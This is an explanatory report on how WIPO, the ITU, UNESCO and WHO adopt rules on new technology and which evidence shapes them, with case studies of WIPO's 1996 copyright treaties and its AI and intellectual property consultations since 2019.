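# How UN Agencies Consult on New Technology, and Which Evidence Shapes the Result

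## What the four agencies can adopt, and how a text gets from proposal to rule

A specialized agency of the United Nations is an international organization with its own founding treaty, members and budget, linked to the UN by an agreement. Four of these agencies deal regularly with new technology. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) covers patents, copyright, trademarks and related rights. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) covers radio frequencies, satellite orbits and the technical standards that let networks connect. The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) covers education, science and culture, and the World Health Organization (WHO) covers health. Between 1996 and 2026, governments and outside groups argued at these agencies over copyright on the internet, 5G signals in frequencies next to those used by weather satellites,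 standards for facial recognition, the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and of devices that read brain activity, AI in medicine, tobacco, and preparation for pandemics.

In each agency, an assembly of member governments (the Member States) makes the decisions, not the UN. A permanent staff, the secretariat, prepares the documents and often writes the first draft. The founding treaties of WHO, the ITU and WIPO forbid the staff to take instructions from any government. The four agencies differ in the kinds of text they can adopt and in what a government has to do, or fail to do, before a text binds it.

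### What binds a state

WHO can adopt the widest range of texts. The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) allows the World Health Assembly, in which every member sits, to adopt conventions, regulations and recommendations. A convention is a treaty that needs a two-thirds vote and binds only the states that accept it through their own constitutional procedures. Every member must act on the question of acceptance within eighteen months, and one that does not accept in that time must give the Director-General a statement of reasons. Once the Assembly has adopted regulations and given notice, they bind every member except those that reject them or enter a reservation (a declared exception) within the period stated in the notice. Recommendations are not binding.

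The opt-out rule is a strong power, and the founders limited it to five subjects: measures against the international spread of disease; the naming of diseases, causes of death and public health practices; standards for diagnostic procedures; the safety, purity and potency of medicines and similar products in international trade; and the advertising and labelling of those products. The list does not include software, though a program that reads X-rays might fall under diagnostic procedures. A chatbot that gives medical advice would be harder to fit.

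Amendments to the International Health Regulations, WHO's rules on the spread of disease, took effect in this way on 31 May 2024. WHO had notified governments 24 months earlier and given them 18 months, until 1 December 2023, to reject the changes or enter reservations. Governments that did neither by then were bound by the amendments, and any later objection would have no effect.

The ITU achieves a similar result differently. Its Constitution makes the International Telecommunication Regulations and the Radio Regulations binding on all Member States. The Radio Regulations govern how states may use the radio spectrum, and world radiocommunication conferences revise them, normally every three to four years. A revision takes effect for states that have notified their consent. It also applies provisionally to a state that signed it without objecting, and if that state then stays silent for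 thirty-six months, the Constitution treats the silence as consent. As a large exception, governments retain "entire freedom" over military radio installations.

The ITU calls its technical standards Recommendations. Its Constitution does not list them among its binding instruments, so no state has to follow them. But a voluntary standard can become hard to avoid. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) describes how a private organization's standard becomes the global rule when that organization is the uncontested focal point in its field. The ITU often has rivals, so some of its standards become hard to avoid and others go unused.

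UNESCO's General Conference meets every two years. Under the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), it adopts a convention by two-thirds of the members present and voting, and a recommendation by a simple majority. In both cases, each government must put the text before its competent national authorities within a year of the session's close and later report on what it did. A state must therefore consider a recommendation and report on it, but need not follow it. If a draft convention wins a majority short of two-thirds, the Conference may convert it into a recommendation, so a minority can keep a text from becoming binding without defeating it.

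Unlike the other three agencies, WIPO has no procedure for adopting new treaties in its founding convention of 1967. Its task is to encourage international agreements, and a body of its members can pass recommendations by a two-thirds majority. Governments adopt the treaties at a diplomatic conference, a one-off meeting that WIPO's General Assembly typically calls and that has its own rules. WIPO described this process in May 2024, just after its members agreed a treaty on patents that draw on genetic resources and traditional knowledge. The *Rules of Procedure of the Diplomatic Conference* (2024) for that meeting required consensus as far as possible and otherwise two-thirds of the delegations present and voting, not counting abstentions. Signing a treaty signals intent but does not bind a government, and the genetic resources treaty needs fifteen parties before it takes effect.

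### The stages, and where outsiders get in

A text starts with a mandate, a decision by governments that a subject deserves an international rule. UNESCO has the most explicit calendar after that. A proposal for a convention or recommendation needs a preliminary study of the technical and legal problems before it can go on the General Conference's agenda, and the Executive Board (58 elected states) must examine the study at least ninety days before the session. The Conference then decides by simple majority whether to regulate, how far, and with which kind of text. It cannot vote on the text itself until its next ordinary session, so two years is the normal minimum, although the Conference can suspend most of these rules by a two-thirds vote.

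The time in between goes mostly to drafting and government comments. The Director-General sends governments a preliminary report, often with a first draft, at least fourteen months before the session. Governments can comment until ten months before the session, and a final report with a full draft follows seven months before it. If the Conference has asked for a special committee, technical and legal experts appointed by governments then meet to rework the draft, and their version must go out seventy days before the session.

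Companies, universities and campaign groups have no right to comment at any stage of this calendar. They take part earlier or by invitation. The secretariat can open a public consultation on a draft or convene an expert committee. The Director-General chooses the committee's members, or asks governments to, and decides how to use their report. Members serve in a personal capacity, and their meetings are normally private. A seat on the committee gives an outsider more influence than written comments later, because the committee starts without a draft.

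WIPO's path to a treaty can be much longer. Colombia made the proposal behind the genetic resources treaty in 1999, negotiations began in 2001, and the diplomatic conference met from 13 to 24 May 2024. Such a conference opens with a draft called the Basic Proposal, which gives whoever writes it an advantage, though not a decisive one. The conference starts from the wording outside square brackets. Brackets mark wording that governments have not yet agreed on, and under the 2024 rules this wording dropped out unless a delegation proposed it again as an amendment. An amendment needed a second delegation's support to go to a vote, and then a simple majority to pass.

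Observers at that conference could attend the plenary and the two main committees, speak when the chair invited them, and submit written statements, which staff distributed in the languages the observer had supplied. They could not propose amendments. The drafting and steering committees met in private, as did the working groups where delegates negotiated wording, though the working groups made some allowance for observers. WIPO staff could make suggestions in any of these meetings at any time. An observer who wants to change a sentence at this stage has to find a delegation willing to propose the change. Joining a delegation is more direct, and is possible because governments can choose advisers from companies or campaign groups.

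At the ITU, the same study groups do the technical work and draft the standards. Companies and other bodies that pay to join, called Sector Members, send engineers to these groups alongside government officials. Sector Members submit proposals, which the ITU calls contributions, may chair meetings, and take part in adopting the standards. Radiocommunication assemblies also supply the technical groundwork for the Radio Regulations, but these are a treaty, and only states vote on them. Under the *Convention of the International Telecommunication Union*, one or two world radiocommunication conferences normally fall between the union's four-yearly plenipotentiary conferences, so a party that loses an argument gets another chance fairly soon.

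WHO's constitution sets no single timetable for turning a proposal into a rule. The Executive Board can put proposals to the Assembly on its own initiative and set up committees, and the Assembly can create any body it needs to negotiate a treaty. The Assembly may also invite outside organizations to take part without a vote. WHO has separate rules on dealing with companies and other non-state bodies.

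The wording is fixed once a text is adopted. Each state then signs, ratifies, accepts, rejects or stays silent, depending on the instrument, and outside groups turn to national ministries and parliaments.

The table covers the main decision-making meetings. The WIPO conference rules are from 2024, and another conference could adopt different ones.

| Meeting | Who may attend | Who may speak | Who may submit text | Who votes |
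|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO diplomatic conference | WIPO members, the European Union, other UN members, invited observers | Delegations; observers when the chair invites them | WIPO members and the EU propose amendments; observers may only submit statements | One vote per WIPO member; the EU may cast its members' votes in their place |
| ITU treaty conferences | Member States; others on the terms of the ITU Convention | Member States; others on the same terms | Member States | One vote per Member State |
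| ITU standards work | Member States and Sector Members | Both; Sector Members may also chair | Both, through contributions | Sector Members share in adopting standards; in a formal vote, one vote per Member State |
| UNESCO General Conference | Up to five delegates per state; observer organizations; the public, within limits | Delegates; observers as the rules of procedure allow | Governments, through comments and amendments | One vote per Member State |
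| WHO Health Assembly | Up to three delegates per state, with advisers; invited organizations, national ones only if their government consents | Delegates; invited organizations on the Assembly's conditions | Governments and the Executive Board | One vote per Member State |

Although governments have equal votes, a small ministry may send one person to a meeting that splits into several parallel groups, while a large delegation or a trade association can cover them all. A government that falls about two years behind on its dues also loses its vote at the ITU and ordinarily at UNESCO, and the Health Assembly may suspend its vote at WHO.

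### Kinds of evidence

People send very different kinds of material to these meetings, and too much of it is called "evidence". Measurements and modelling are the easiest to check because another laboratory can repeat the work. For example, an engineer can measure how much energy a transmitter leaks into a neighbouring frequency band, then use a model to estimate how that leakage affects a satellite's readings. Disputes are usually about the assumptions, such as how many transmitters there will be and how close together.

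In a systematic review, reviewers gather every study on a question through a search method they fix in advance, and judge how reliable each study is. WHO has a formal scheme for grading the result. The method works poorly for new technologies because the studies often do not exist yet. Experts fill the gap by saying what they think is likely. The value of their judgement depends on who chose them and on whether the published document records their disagreements.

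Legal argument concerns what existing treaties require and whether a draft clause would fit national law. Anyone with the texts can check it. It can show that a rule is unnecessary or unworkable, but is little help in judging whether the rule would do any good. Testimony comes from people with direct experience. Indigenous Peoples and local communities took part in WIPO's talks on genetic resources, which dealt with what happens to their knowledge when others patent inventions based on it. Testimony can reveal a harm that nobody has thought to measure, but it cannot by itself show how common the harm is.

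Another kind of evidence is the statement of interest, such as a claim that a rule would cost an industry too much or that a ministry cannot accept it. These statements are poor evidence about the technology, but they help show who will resist the rule. Negotiators are right to give them some weight, since a treaty achieves little if the main states refuse to ratify it. They can be hard to separate from other evidence, because a single submission often contains several kinds and an interest can be built into a model's assumptions. One rough check is to ask whether a claim would be as convincing without the submitter's name. A sound measurement would be, but a statement of interest would lose nearly all its force.

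### What capture would look like

Capture is the standard worry about rule-making bodies. In the 2009 collection *The Politics of Global Regulation*, Mattli and Woods describe special interests or small groups of powerful firms hijacking regulation, and argue that this is nowhere easier than at the global level. That is plausible for the four agencies, because few members of the public follow a study group in Geneva, while a firm with a product at stake can send someone to every session.

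Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, gives the usual definition of capture as a process that turns policy away from the public interest and towards a regulated industry, and complains that people abuse the idea. This definition presupposes agreement on what the public interest is, which governments at an international conference seldom have. *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking* (2013) defines capture without that assumption, as control of an agency's policy decisions by some subset of people or organizations outside it. That suits a national regulator better than a UN agency, whose member governments are insiders and are supposed to be in control. A government captures a UN agency when it alone, or with a few allies, controls what all the members should decide together.

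A workable definition of capture for these agencies combines elements of each, requiring both that a narrow group controls the process and that the result serves that group at the public's expense. A company has not captured a standard if its wording was adopted because its measurements were right. Doole, Stephens and Bertram, who write on environmental regulation, distinguish several types of capture and warn that weak or narrow definitions leave much of the harm unrecognized. Three types matter here, and each would leave different evidence.

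Industry capture shows in a final text that follows the regulated firms' wording on points that affect their profits, even though independent evidence pointed the other way and other submitters with equally good evidence got none of the changes they asked for. Attendance lists are much weaker evidence, because companies that build the networks have reason to attend ITU meetings in large numbers.

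Capture by a state would show up as a late change made in a closed session, in a direction that one government wanted and with no new evidence to explain it. Consensus makes this easy, because a single delegation can demand concessions in return for dropping its objection. One such change proves little, because governments are entitled to bargain for their own people. The case becomes strong when the same government also supplies the chair or pays for the staff who draft the texts, and the results follow its preferences across several texts.

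A circle of experts is the hardest case. Governments hand technical work to expert bodies partly because their own regulators lack the knowledge, as The Regulatory Review notes, so some dependence on experts is intended. That dependence starts to look like capture if the same people write the background study, sit on the drafting panel and are cited in its references, if the text recommends more of what they supply, and if critics from other disciplines commented and received no answer. The best test would be to give the same evidence to a second panel with different members. Agencies hardly ever pay for one, though two agencies sometimes take up the same question independently.

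All of these checks depend on records. A researcher can compare a published submission with the final text line by line, but private expert meetings and closed working groups leave little to compare. Missing records are as consistent with capture as with ordinary compromise.

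## WIPO's 1996 internet treaties: three drafts, two adopted

In December 1996 governments met in Geneva to settle how copyright should work on the internet. WIPO convened the conference and put forward three draft treaties, on authors' copyright, the rights of performers and record producers, and databases. According to the U.S. *Senate Executive Report 105-25*, delegates from more than 160 countries took part. On 20 December they adopted the WIPO Copyright Treaty and the WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty (a phonogram is a sound recording). They never negotiated the database draft. They also dropped or softened the clauses of the copyright draft that most worried telephone companies, internet providers and makers of electronic equipment.

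### Five years of committees

The process began with the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which governments had last revised in 1971. In 1989 its members approved a committee to examine whether it needed a supplement, and the committee first met in November 1991. In 1992 they split the work between two committees. One took copyright, and its ten subjects included computer programs, databases, rental and satellite broadcasting, but not the internet. The other took the rights of performers and record producers. WIPO called both Committees of Experts, but their members were governments, not people serving in a personal capacity.

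Until December 1994 the committees worked from papers by WIPO's staff. The Director General then invited proposals from governments and the European Commission, and eleven governments and the European Community sent them. A group of fifteen African countries and a group of seventeen Latin American and Caribbean countries added joint proposals in early 1996. In February 1996 the committees recommended a conference for that December and asked their chairman, the Finnish official Jukka Liedes, to write the drafts. They had not decided how many treaties they wanted. Liedes wrote three, judging that this came closest to what most delegations expected, and WIPO published them on 30 August.

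Governments had spent five years on the older subjects before they took up the internet, and they spent less than a year on the digital clauses, which caused most of the trouble. In the notes to the copyright draft, WIPO's *Basic Proposal for the Substantive Provisions of the Treaty on Certain Questions* (1996), Liedes listed the governments behind each clause. The earliest proposals listed there on copy protection date from the February 1996 session, and the wording on internet transmission dates from May. *Summary of International Copyright and IP Activities* (Jaszi, 2001), which seems to predate the conference, describes this "digital agenda" as a recent addition at the urging of the United States.

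### Temporary copies

Copyright gives authors control over the reproduction of their work. A computer has to copy a file into its working memory to show it on a screen, and networks make further copies as they transmit it. If all these copies count as reproductions, reading a web page requires permission or a legal exception.

Article 7 of the draft extended the reproduction right to "direct and indirect reproduction of their works, whether permanent or temporary". A second paragraph let each country exempt temporary copies that only made a work perceptible, or that were transient or incidental, if the use itself was authorized or lawful. But no country had to create the exemption, and without it the legality of ordinary browsing would have been in doubt.

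Liedes defended the clause in the notes that WIPO published with it. He argued that the Berne Convention already covered reproduction "in any manner or form", which seemed to include copies in a computer's memory. Some uses of a work might one day involve only temporary copies, so a reproduction right that ignored them could become worthless. Countries read the convention differently, and he argued that authors and users needed a single reading, which only confirming that temporary copies counted could effectively provide.

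Liedes wrote that the clause was well within "any fair interpretation" of the convention, but eight paragraphs later wrote that some countries might consider very short-lived copies to fall outside it. For those countries the clause would have been a new rule rather than a clarification, which weakens the argument. Liedes also recorded the committees' warning that a wide right might have unintended effects, and answered that exceptions could prevent them.

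Telephone companies and internet providers opposed the clause on temporary copies because their equipment makes such copies constantly. As evidence, they described how networks operate, which engineers could confirm. Liedes's notes on the article don't estimate what authors were losing through temporary copies, so the case for the clause relied on legal argument and a forecast.

The conference dropped Article 7. Delegates instead adopted an agreed statement, a short text that accompanies a treaty and guides its interpretation but is not one of its articles. According to the agreed statements published by WIPO (1996), storing a protected work "in digital form in an electronic medium" is a reproduction under the Berne Convention. SUNS (1996), a Geneva news bulletin, reported that delegates adopted a similar statement for the recordings treaty.

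That sentence comes from a European Community proposal for the May 1996 session, which would have left the convention's wording alone and recorded an understanding that "permanent or temporary storage" of a work in any electronic medium is a reproduction. The sentence adopted in December is almost the same but omits "permanent or temporary". The Europeans therefore got the form they had first asked for, but without "temporary", the word that mattered most. *WIPO agrees new copyright provisions for digital transmission*, a notice from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, described the result as a decision that existing rules on reproduction could handle temporary copies.

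Bargaining explains this result better than evidence does. The engineering facts made the clause unattractive, but if they had settled the question, the conference could have written an exemption for temporary copies into the treaty. Instead, it chose wording that a government could read either way, so a record company's lawyer could argue that "storage" includes a few seconds in memory and a network's lawyer could argue that it does not.

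### Firms that only carry data

When someone posts a pirated song and a stranger downloads it, the person who posted it, the company that rents out the server and the telephone company whose lines carry the signal have all helped. Article 10 of the draft gave authors control over "any communication to the public of their works", including making a work available so that people could reach it "from a place and at a time individually chosen by them". Liedes had copied the European Community's proposal for the May session, and the right survived as Article 8 of the treaty. The carriers feared that a court would find that they too were communicating the song.

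Liedes had already accepted much of the carriers' point. According to the notes to the draft, the right covered the act of first making a work available to the public, not the supply of server space, connections or equipment that routes signals. The treaty would define the author's right and leave liability for infringement to national law. But the notes would not become part of the treaty, and the carriers wanted a firmer guarantee.

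They had reason to be nervous, because the same question was open in the United States. In 1995 a Clinton administration working group had published a white paper on copyright and digital networks. In her *Wired* article *The Copyright Grab*, Pamela Samuelson attacked the paper and warned that its proposals would force online service providers to snoop through their customers' files.

The conference settled the point with another agreed statement. Under this statement, a firm that supplies only the "physical facilities" for a communication is not, by that fact alone, communicating the work under the treaty or the Berne Convention. The statement is firmer than a note but narrower, since it omits the server space that Liedes had mentioned. It plainly protects a telephone company, but a firm that rents out space on its machines has to argue that it supplies only a physical facility.

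The statement would have protected carriers much less if Article 7 had survived, because a carrier that was not communicating a work would still have been copying it, and an author could have sued over the copy.

Evidence had more influence here than in the dispute over temporary copies. The claim that a cable operator does not choose what passes through the cable is equally convincing whoever makes it, and the chairman had accepted it before the conference began. Copyright owners also lost little by this, because the author's right still applied to the person who posted the song. The carriers' lobbying probably explains why the point moved from the notes to a text that delegates adopted.

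### The ban on defeating copy protection

Publishers and record companies expected to sell works online behind passwords, encryption and copy controls, and wanted the law to stop people from breaking them. Article 13 of the draft would have prohibited anyone from importing, making or distributing a "protection-defeating device", or offering a service with the same effect, if they knew or had reasonable grounds to know that people would use it to infringe. The draft defined such a device as one "the primary purpose or primary effect of which is to circumvent" a protection system.

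Liedes had considered a narrower test, equipment "specifically designed or adapted to circumvent", and rejected it because it would not cover enough. The choice matters for general-purpose machines. If a recorder ignores a copy-control signal because its maker never built in a circuit to detect it, the maker did not design it to defeat anything, but a court might still find that circumvention was its primary effect. The ban could also reach lawful uses. A historian copying a film whose copyright has expired may need the same device as a pirate, and cannot buy one if nobody may sell it. Liedes left this difficulty to national legislation, noting that countries should avoid impeding lawful practices and the use of works in the public domain.

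Makers of recorders and computers objected to the clause on these grounds. Support among governments was also weaker than for the transmission right. Argentina, Brazil and the United States had made proposals on the subject for the February session, the European Community and South Korea followed in May, and China had suggested further study. Neither side could measure much in 1996, when few publishers sold protected works online.

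The clause is Article 11 in the authentic text (WIPO, 1996). It requires "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies against the circumvention of effective technological measures" that authors use in exercising their rights and that restrict acts neither the author nor the law permits. It no longer defines a device or lists forbidden dealings. The duty now concerns the act of circumvention, and each country can decide what protection is adequate. A country could meet the duty by banning devices, punishing people who break the controls, or both.

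This looks like ordinary diplomatic bargaining. The United States got the first international duty to protect copy controls, in wording loose enough for governments that disliked the American version to sign.

Two other changes in the copyright treaty support the same conclusion. One concerned imports, on which the draft gave delegates two options. The first, based mainly on a United States proposal, let authors block imports of copies even after someone had lawfully bought them abroad. The second included no such right and followed the approach of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The African group supported Australia. The adopted treaty includes a right of distribution but no right of importation. Nobody had evidence that could settle who gains from cheap imports, and the United States was outnumbered.

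The second change concerned exceptions, such as those for libraries and teaching. Liedes's draft would have tightened the conditions on countries' existing exceptions, and according to the notes, some would have failed to meet them. No government had submitted a proposal on exceptions for the February session. By December the delegates had agreed that countries could extend existing exceptions allowed by the Berne Convention to the digital environment and create new ones. The government proposals had barely addressed users of copyright works, whose position improved only after the draft became public.

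### The database treaty

The third draft would have created a new property right in databases, in addition to copyright. Copyright protects a database only if the selection or arrangement of its contents is original. WIPO's *Basic Proposal for the Substantive Provisions of the Treaty on Intellectual Property* (1996) would have protected any database that took a "substantial investment" to collect, check, organize or present, even if no one outside the owner's firm had ever seen it.

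The idea came from Europe. The European Commission told the committees in December 1994 that it was preparing such a right within the Community, and the Community proposed treaty wording in February 1996. In March the European Union adopted its own directive, which member countries had to write into national law by 1 January 1998. In May the United States submitted its own treaty proposal, and a matching bill went before Congress that month. The two models differed most in the length of protection, which was 15 years in the directive and 25 in the bill.

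Supporters argued that building a database takes a great deal of money and labour, while a competitor can copy it for almost nothing. The US Supreme Court had exposed a gap in the law in 1991, when it ruled in *Feist v. Rural Telephone Service*, a dispute over telephone listings, that copyright in a collection of facts is "necessarily thin". Lower courts then held that copyright could not stop a rival from copying large amounts of factual material. Liedes concluded that investment in databases "will not take place" without stable and uniform protection.

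This was poor evidence. The ruling and the later cases showed a gap in the law, but not that the gap was reducing investment. Liedes's own notes suggest it was not, since they describe database production as expanding rapidly worldwide. Liedes also conceded in the notes that copyright seemed to give databases all the protection they needed in some countries. The notes on the treaty's scope contain no figures for losses from copying. Some countries already had special database rights, but the European directive, on which the draft relied heavily, was less than six months old and had no results yet.

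Opponents argued that the database treaty would harm people who use data. *A Primer On The Proposed WIPO Treaty On Database Extraction Rights* (Love, 1996), written in late October for the Consumer Project on Technology, an American campaign group, argued that the treaty would severely curtail the public's right to use public domain material once somebody had stored it in a database. The same month, the presidents of the US National Academy of Sciences, the National Academy of Engineering and the Institute of Medicine wrote to the Commerce Secretary to object on behalf of research and education. Scientists routinely combine large parts of existing data sets and publish the result. Under the draft, they could need the owner's permission to take a substantial part, even when every item was a plain fact. The academies could not measure the harm from a law that did not yet exist, so their evidence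 too was a forecast. But they knew how researchers use data, and the treaty's supporters had offered no comparable account of how owners would behave.

Delegates at the December 1996 conference did not discuss the third draft, a database treaty. The main reason was a shortage of time, according to an early 1997 paper, apparently by the senior WIPO official Mihály Ficsor and reposted on copyright.ru. In a recommendation published by WIPO, the conference called for WIPO's members to meet in the first quarter of 1997 to schedule further work on a database treaty.

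That further work did not produce a treaty, which suggests that lack of time was not the real obstacle. WIPO held an information meeting on databases in September 1997, and the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU) and its data committee (CODATA) sent observers. Their report, *WIPO Information Meeting on Database Protection*, describes a consensus that the subject was not ready for WIPO action, though the European Union and most of the European delegations that spoke disagreed. The United States spoke first and urged governments to discuss basic policy fully before seeking any international agreement, although it had sent WIPO a complete draft treaty sixteen months earlier.

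The economic evidence had not changed before that reversal, but American politics had, once scientists, librarians and firms that reuse data noticed the treaty. Congress had also not passed the bill. The European Union still wanted the treaty but could not get it adopted without the United States. The shortage of time explains why the conference did not adopt it, and domestic politics in the United States explains why it failed in the years that followed.

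### Going to Geneva to get round Congress

Critics had charged since before the conference that American officials had taken to Geneva proposals they could not get through Congress. Samuelson, a law professor, gave the fullest version of this charge in 1997. The 1995 white paper had led to bills in both houses, but they stalled in 1996, largely because copyright owners and internet companies could not agree on who should be liable. Bruce Lehman, the head of the US patent office, had chaired the group that wrote the white paper and led the American delegation in Geneva. Jaszi complained that the United States was pressing for early treaties on issues where Congress had not yet legislated and American copyright specialists remained deeply divided.

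The charge fits the clause on copy protection best, because the stalled bills would have banned devices using almost the same "primary purpose or effect" test as Liedes's draft. It also fits databases, where the American treaty proposal and the bill appeared in the same month and the bill's sponsors intended the two to match. It fits temporary copies and internet transmission less well, since their wording came from the European Community, although the white paper took a similar view of copies in computer memory. Unlike the United States, the Community had already passed its database law at home and was trying to export it.

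One reply is that an American president cannot ratify a treaty of this kind without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Treaty Document 105-17* (1997) records that President Clinton sent both treaties there in July 1997. They also needed legislation passed by both houses, so Congress kept the final decision. A second reply is that WIPO's committees had been at work for almost four years when the white paper appeared.

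A treaty changes the question that a legislature faces. In 1996 members of Congress could ask whether the country needed a ban on circumvention. After Geneva they were deciding how to carry out a promise that the government had already negotiated, and refusing would have embarrassed it abroad. In October 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans the sale of devices designed primarily to defeat copy protection. The treaty did not require the device ban, which its supporters had failed to win in Geneva, but the duty to implement the treaty gave them another chance to seek it in Congress. The carriers used the same opportunity, and the Act also limits the liability of internet providers.

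The conference rejected the American text on both devices and imports, which it would not have done if the United States had captured WIPO. Copyright owners had their greatest influence earlier, when governments were submitting proposals and few others were paying attention. Their opponents had three months to organize between the publication of the drafts and the conference, and the need for broad agreement gave them bargaining power.

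Neither treaty could take effect until thirty states had joined, which took several more years. WIPO's members set half that number for the 2024 treaty on genetic resources. SUNS reported that delegates had put off extending the recordings treaty to performers in films and other audiovisual work. A later conference agreed on nearly everything except how performers' rights pass to producers, and WIPO's members did not complete a treaty on audiovisual performances until 2012.

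## WIPO's talks on artificial intelligence since 2019

WIPO held its first meeting on AI and intellectual property policy, called the WIPO Conversation, on 27 September 2019. Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups attended. Since then WIPO has collected about 250 sets of comments and held at least ten more sessions. In 2026 it opened a yearly Global Forum and a network of technical experts, but none of this work has produced any binding or non-binding rules.

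The first session had a modest aim, which WIPO describes as working out together which questions policymakers need to ask. The participants agreed in outline to hold a more structured series of talks, starting with a list of issues that WIPO's staff would draft.

### Who answered the call for comments

WIPO published its *Draft Issues Paper on Intellectual Property Policy and Artificial Intelligence* on 13 December 2019. The paper covers thirteen issues under six headings: patents, copyright, data, designs, the technology gap between countries, and accountability when patent and trademark offices use AI to make decisions. Its questions include whether patent applicants should be able to name an AI program as the inventor, and whether training an AI system on copyright works without permission infringes copyright.

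People had until 14 February 2020 to reply. WIPO wanted to know only whether it had identified the right issues and whether it had missed any. It wrote that answers to the questions themselves "are not required at this stage". Anyone could reply by email, whereas outsiders need an invitation to WIPO's treaty conferences. WIPO published the replies.

WIPO says it received more than 250 submissions, and its public database supports that figure. The database holds 264 records, about eight of which repeat a text, usually in another language.

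| WIPO's label | Records | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 120 | Private persons, plus ten universities and research institutes |
| Corporations | 60 | Companies, but also the Wikimedia Foundation and the American Bar Association |
| Non-governmental organizations | 46 | Mostly industry, professional and rightsholder associations |
| Member States | 35 | 23 governments, several with more than one record |
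| Intergovernmental organizations | 3 | The European Union, its intellectual property office, and the South Centre |

These labels don't reliably identify who was speaking. A law professor who wrote alone counts as an individual, so we can't tell from the database how many academics took part. Trade associations appear under two headings. The recording industry submitted at least six times, through its international federation and through national bodies in Britain, Germany, Italy, India and the United States. A tally of submissions therefore overstates the number of independent views.

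Europe supplied 80 records, 23 of them British, and North America supplied 32. China (with Hong Kong) and Latin America and the Caribbean supplied 23 each, India 19 and Africa 18. Another 31 are labelled "international". Most of the Indian and African records come from individuals. Morocco's was the only African government to comment, and the governments of India and Brazil did not.

Chinese technology firms, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Xiaomi, were prominent among the companies that commented. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sent no comments under their own names, but two associations representing large American technology firms sent theirs. Groups that defend users of copyright works, such as Creative Commons and the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions, also commented.

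Submitters could choose which issues to address. Roughly 150 records deal with copyright in works made by AI, roughly 140 with AI inventors, and about 100 with training AI on copyright works. Only about 50 address the technology gap, the issue closest to the interests of the many poorer governments that did not take part.

Many people gave answers, although WIPO had not asked for any. IPWatchdog (2020), a news site on patents, quoted several. Intel wanted the law to bar AI programs from being inventors, and Philips wanted to keep the usual test, under which an inventor is whoever contributed to the solution. The professional body for British patent attorneys said its members disagreed with one another. Ericsson thought the concept of an inventor might need revising once artificial general intelligence existed, but not before. From these legal arguments and statements of position, WIPO could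 learn where people disagreed, but not whether patents on AI-made inventions would lead to more invention.

### What the comments changed

WIPO published the revised paper on 29 May 2020, fifteen weeks after the deadline. The paper does not attribute its edits to particular submissions, so a match between a request and an edit suggests influence but does not prove it.

Some of WIPO's revisions closely match the submissions. Submitters had pointed out that the draft did not explicitly address trademarks or trade secrets, and the revised paper, *Intellectual Property policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), has a new section on each. IBM's British company and Siemens were among those asking WIPO to clarify the phrase "inventions autonomously generated by AI". The revised paper opens with a glossary that defines AI-generated output as the product of AI without human intervention, and AI-assisted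 output as the product of AI with material human intervention or direction. It then includes a question on how much human input counts as material. Australia had suggested a question about how to resolve disputes if an AI program became an inventor or owner, and the revised paper includes a question on disputes.

The patents section grew from 17 questions to 25. IPWatchdog's *WIPO Revises and Expands AI Policy Issues* (2020) counted eight questions on AI-generated inventions under the inventorship heading, up from three in the draft. The new ones include whether refusing to grant patents would lead applicants to hide AI's role, and whether every application should therefore declare it.

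WIPO also withdrew the draft's claim that "it would now seem clear that inventions can be autonomously generated by AI". It replaced this in the revised paper with the weaker claim that the role of AI in the invention process clearly "is increasing". This was probably the most important edit, because the draft took for granted a point that several submitters disputed, and a reader who accepted it would have moved straight on to asking who should own such inventions.

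Other edits made existing law the starting point. The draft asked whether governments should create new rights in data or whether current law was enough, and the revision puts current law first. The draft also asked whether the law should "permit or require" applicants to name an AI program as inventor, but the revision no longer suggests requiring it. The patent and copyright sections now both start by asking whether AI-generated output needs the incentive these rights provide. The revision also adds a question about what evidence would justify a new system of rights, which would have been useful in the 1996 database draft.

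Where submitters disagreed, WIPO left the wording unchanged in order to stay neutral, as it explained in the introduction. It also left out anything beyond intellectual property, such as ethics and privacy. The neutrality rule protected staff from the charge of taking sides, which is serious in an agency that serves nearly every government. But the rule gave no weight to the quality of the evidence. A careful study would have counted no more than a bare assertion on the other side, and a submitter could keep wording in place just by defending it. This approach works for a list of questions, but not for writing a treaty.

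Developing countries got less of what they asked for. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, asked in its *Submission on IP Policy and AI, February 2020* (2020) for a paper that would inform governments' discussion without pre-empting it, and for more attention to WIPO's Development Agenda, a set of commitments to take poorer countries' needs into account. The neutrality rule met the first request. The section on the technology gap gained only one question, on cooperation between countries at a similar technological level, and does not mention the Development Agenda.

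### Six more years of talks

The second session of the Conversation was held online from 7 to 9 July 2020 and covered AI-made works and inventions, and data. A session on trademarks and capacity building followed on 4 November, and the two sessions drew almost 100 written interventions. INSME's *WIPO Third Conversation on Intellectual Property and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), from a network concerned with small businesses, reports participants from more than 130 countries in November. The written comments had come from far fewer countries. The fourth session, in September 2021, returned to data, and the sixth, a year later, to AI inventions. WIPO later widened the series to "frontier technologies".

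The first Global Forum on IP and AI met in Geneva on 9 and 10 November 2026. According to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, WIPO's Director General, Daren Tang, asked what the IP system should protect and reward in the age of AI, how it should adapt faster, and how creators, AI developers and the public could agree on workable arrangements for licences and payment. The sessions covered authorship and inventorship, AI training, the protection of human characteristics, and IP administration. Participants broadly agreed that AI challenges the concepts of author and inventor, and that the system needs a new balance between incentives, competition, access and the public interest. WIPO plans to hold the Forum every year.

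The December 2019 draft covered all four of those subjects, with likenesses and voices under the heading of deep fakes. In a note added in 2026, WIPO calls the 2020 paper "a remarkably accurate assessment" of the questions that still shape the debate. The Forum's programme supports this, but it also shows how little governments have agreed on in seven years.

The Conversation could not have settled anything by itself, because WIPO set it up for discussion and its sessions adopt no texts. WIPO's standing committees of governments handle negotiation, and WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange* describes the Conversation as running "in parallel" with them. A government that wanted a rule on AI would have to persuade the others to open a negotiation in those committees.

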